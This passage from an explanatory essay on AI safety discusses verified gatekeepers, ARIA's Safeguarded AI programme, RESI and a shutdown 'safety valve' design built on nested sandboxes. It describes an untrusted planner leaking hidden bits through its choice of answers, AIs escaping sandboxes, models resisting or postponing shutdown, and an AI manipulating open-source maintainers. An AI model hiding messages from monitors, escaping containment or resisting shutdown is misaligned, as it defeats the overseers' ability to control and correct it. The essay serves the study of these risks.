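This model is sound, meaning that it contains only true statements, although it leaves out almost everything about people. Because the model is so simple, the robot will sometimes brake for a person who is walking away. The planner can be a network of any size, because the proof depends only on the gatekeeper and the backup controller. But if someone runs at 3 metres per second, the assumption is false and the proof no longer applies.

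An untrusted planner could also send hidden messages through its choice among safe answers. If eight routes are equally short, choosing one can convey three bits. The gatekeeper can limit this by requiring a proof that the answer is the only acceptable one, such as the first of the shortest routes in alphabetical order. The planner can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit.

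In *Containment Verification*, Moon and Varshney (2026) applied a similar idea to an agent framework, the ordinary software through which a language model acts. Their guarantee covers the actions the framework permits. It holds whatever the model's values are, as long as every effect the model has on the outside world passes through the verified software.

### Does the difficulty just move?

Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to systems of symbols, not the physical world. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used formal verification to show that the software on the Perseverance rover's lander would not fail because of its own bugs. By one estimate, software accounts for only about 20 percent of the risk of failure on Mars missions. The proof did not cover other risks, such as a faulty transistor or the physics of the landing.

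Dickson also thinks that the most serious AI threats are too complex to model. To prove that a DNA sequence is harmless, one would apparently have to simulate its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of a single, unusually simple cell. Simulating a body would also require detailed initial data about a particular body. Even if someone produced a proof about a DNA synthesis machine, its owner would still have to establish that the physical machine matched the one in the proof.

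*Formal Verification is Overrated* (Hatfield-Dodds, 2024) makes the objection more general. Someone who proves that an AI is safe according to a world model still has to show that the model matches the world, so the problem has only "moved". Hatfield-Dodds would rather people spent their time asking directly what could go wrong and why. The talk also argues that building only AI tools with no goals of their own would not avoid the problem, because anyone could turn such a tool into an agent by asking it what action would be best and connecting its answers to a robot.

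Defenders of Guaranteed Safe AI reply that Dickson is considering the wrong proof. A DNA synthesis machine could check each order against a list of sequences approved by a biosafety board. The proof would then only need to show that the machine cannot make anything else, which would not require simulating a body. For viruses, one could check each sequence and forbid any whose proteins might let the virus into a human cell. This would also rule out some useful gene therapies, just as the gatekeeper in the warehouse sometimes stops the robot unnecessarily.

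They add that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that in theirs the assumptions are at least written down where others can check them. A monitor can compare the world with the model while the system runs, and switch to the backup controller if they differ. This check is useful because the guarantee holds only if the model matches the world, although one critic replied that nobody who really had a guarantee would need a monitor.

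The monitor may still be too slow. If someone starts running towards the robot from 4.25 metres away and the robot brakes at once, the two cover 4 metres between them before the robot stops, narrowly avoiding a collision. If the monitor takes half a second to detect the runner, they would need 6.5 metres to avoid one.

The defenders' replies work best when they replace a hard question with one that ordinary measurement can answer. Nobody can easily prove that a large network will always avoid people, but a few weeks of camera footage would show how fast people move in the warehouse. Confirming that a machine matches its proof is still hard, although designers can at least check that a robot is running the right software.

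There may be no such easier question for a chatbot. The defenders accept that their approach is a poor fit for open-ended conversation, and recommend it for domains that science understands well, such as power grids and supply chains. Critics fairly complain that the defenders talk about these domains when asked whether the approach is feasible, but about advanced AI in general when asked why it is important. A gatekeeper could have kept Mythos 5 away from the open-source project, but no available specification could have enabled the gatekeeper to identify which messages to a maintainer were manipulative.

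### Safeguarded AI and RESI in 2026

Dalrymple's Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA set out in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in critical industries under mathematical guarantees. Its leaders hoped this would create a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers. The programme now aims instead to make society more resilient, beginning with cybersecurity. In a revised plan from May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann explains that the programme changed because AI progressed faster than expected and timely international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

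ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page gives the programme's total funding as £59 million. ARIA moved £18 million of this from training specialised AI models to building open-source tools for modelling and verification. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general-purpose models would probably soon acquire the necessary skills anyway. Claude's later proofs for 123 open-source libraries support that judgement. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids and water systems.

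The warehouse robot would have fitted ARIA's earlier plan better, which included a second round of funding for applications that combine software with physical processes. ARIA dropped that round, though projects from the first will run to completion. One of these studies pharmaceutical supply chains, and its team interviewed more than 80 people who work in them and built mathematical models of their processes. In a newer funding call, open until 1 July 2026, ARIA sought teams to build and verify security-critical components, and other teams to attack them. Dalrymple is now a technical adviser. The programme ends in late 2027.

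One tool Ammann describes is a store for *certificates*, mathematical objects that are hard to find but easy to check. For example, to prove that the backup controller always brings the robot to its parking bay, we could write a whole number on every cell, with 0 only at the bay, and check that each of the controller's moves leads to a cell with a lower number. A robot that starts on a cell marked 12 must then arrive within 12 moves. An AI can search for suitable numbers, and a small, trusted program can check them. For more complicated systems, a neural network can replace the written numbers.

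Ammann expects that as AI produces more of the proofs, people will have to concentrate on auditing specifications and assumptions. How far such work can rely on AI that may itself be misaligned is an open question in the plan.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) is a new nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts. The cryptographers Shafi Goldwasser and Vinod Vaikuntanathan founded it with Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's Safety Systems team to do so. They want to give AI safety the kind of precise definitions and mechanisms that turned cryptography from a cycle of breaking and patching codes into a science. One of their questions is whether guarantees still hold when people combine models, tools and institutions. This is the problem of the cleaning robot and its repeater on a much larger scale. RESI has not yet chosen the topics or leaders of its working groups, so it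 is too early to judge the approach by its results.

### A shutdown valve for more capable successors

Each new model may be more capable than the one people tested. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) proposes a design that would switch an AI off when it became too capable. The AI's main goal is to be shut down, and its secondary goal is to be helpful.

The AI runs inside two nested sandboxes, which are barriers that restrict what software can do. The outer one is as strong as possible. The inner one is deliberately weak, and an AI that gets out of it can immediately press a shutdown button, which is its main goal. An AI that cannot get out works on its secondary goal instead. An AI that is capable enough to be worrying therefore gets out and switches itself off.

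The designers have to make sure that the AI can use every dangerous capability to shut itself down. If they are worried about unrestricted internet access, they can set up a website that shuts the AI down as soon as anyone visits it, and give the AI the address. If they are worried about manipulation, they can let the AI shut itself down by solving puzzles about what other people are thinking, which should be easier than manipulating a real person.

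Such an AI might spend all its time trying to escape, like the robot that paced on the shutdown tile. If shutdown has absolute priority, even a tiny chance of escape is worth more than any amount of useful work. Conitzer thinks designers can set things up so that the AI is soon better off giving up and working. For example, if shutdown is worth 1,000 to a robot and an hour of deliveries is worth 1, it should return to work once its chance of escaping in the next hour falls below 0.1 percent.

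Conitzer also sketches a theorem, which describes an AI by a list of scores for its capabilities. For every dangerous list c, there has to be another list a, with lower scores throughout, for which four assumptions hold:

1. Every AI with scores of at least a can get out of the inner sandbox.
2. People will try out an AI with scores b, between a and c, and finish evaluating it before they try anything more powerful.
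3. That AI will immediately get out and press the button.
4. People will then stop creating stronger AI.

It follows that nobody will ever create a dangerous AI, because people would try b before reaching c, b would switch itself off, and they would stop there.

Suppose the scores are for hacking and persuasion, and c is (8, 6), a is (5, 3) and b is (6, 5). Developers will get their warning if they try b, but not if they go straight from (4, 2) to (8, 6). The condition on a also has a small flaw. If the lowest possible score is 0, no list can be lower on both scores than (9, 0), which could describe a system that is excellent at hacking but has no ability to persuade. Allowing some scores to be equal solves this problem, and the proof still works.

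The sandbox assumption requires designers to anticipate every dangerous capability. It also conflicts with how companies use AI. AISI deliberately gave its agents internet access, so if Conitzer's website had been in place and the agents had been given the right goal, every one of them could have shut itself down immediately. The valve therefore suits systems that do not need the dangerous capability. For systems that need internet access, designers would have to find a test that separates ordinary use from dangerous use.

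The assumption of gradual progress is also uncertain. In ARIA's interview, Dalrymple recalled that every frontier model of the previous year had been more capable than expected. Developers who underestimate the next model could easily skip the range between a and c. Even if progress is gradual, an AI might take years to find its way out, and people might depend on it by then. Conitzer therefore recommends puzzles that an AI either solves immediately or never solves.

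The evidence is least favourable to the assumption that the AI will press the button at once. Hudson's agents that received a bonus of 128 for shutdown mostly failed to learn to accept it, although accepting was their best policy. In *ShutdownMod*, some language models responded to a shutdown request by hurrying to finish their work. Conitzer notes that an AI previously trained to complete every task might likewise postpone its shutdown until it had achieved its secondary goal. It might also help similar AIs to shut down before it did so itself, if it took its own choice as evidence of what they would do for it. The theorem needs an AI that reliably pursues the goal its designers gave it. Building one is itself an alignment problem, though shutdown is a much simpler goal than human values.

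Finally, people have to stop when the AI keeps switching itself off. A company with such an AI has no product to sell, and the easiest remedy is to strengthen the inner sandbox. If the company does this often enough, the AI will already be dangerous by the time it can reach the button. ARIA's doubts about international agreement on gatekeepers suggest that a general agreement to stop would also be hard to reach.

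Conitzer calls the assumptions strong and offers the valve as an addition to other safety methods. It might help even if designers overlooked some dangerous capabilities, because an AI could first acquire one that they had anticipated. But adding the valve can cause harm. If a hospital had come to rely on the warehouse robot for its medicines, the robot could do serious damage by reaching its button.
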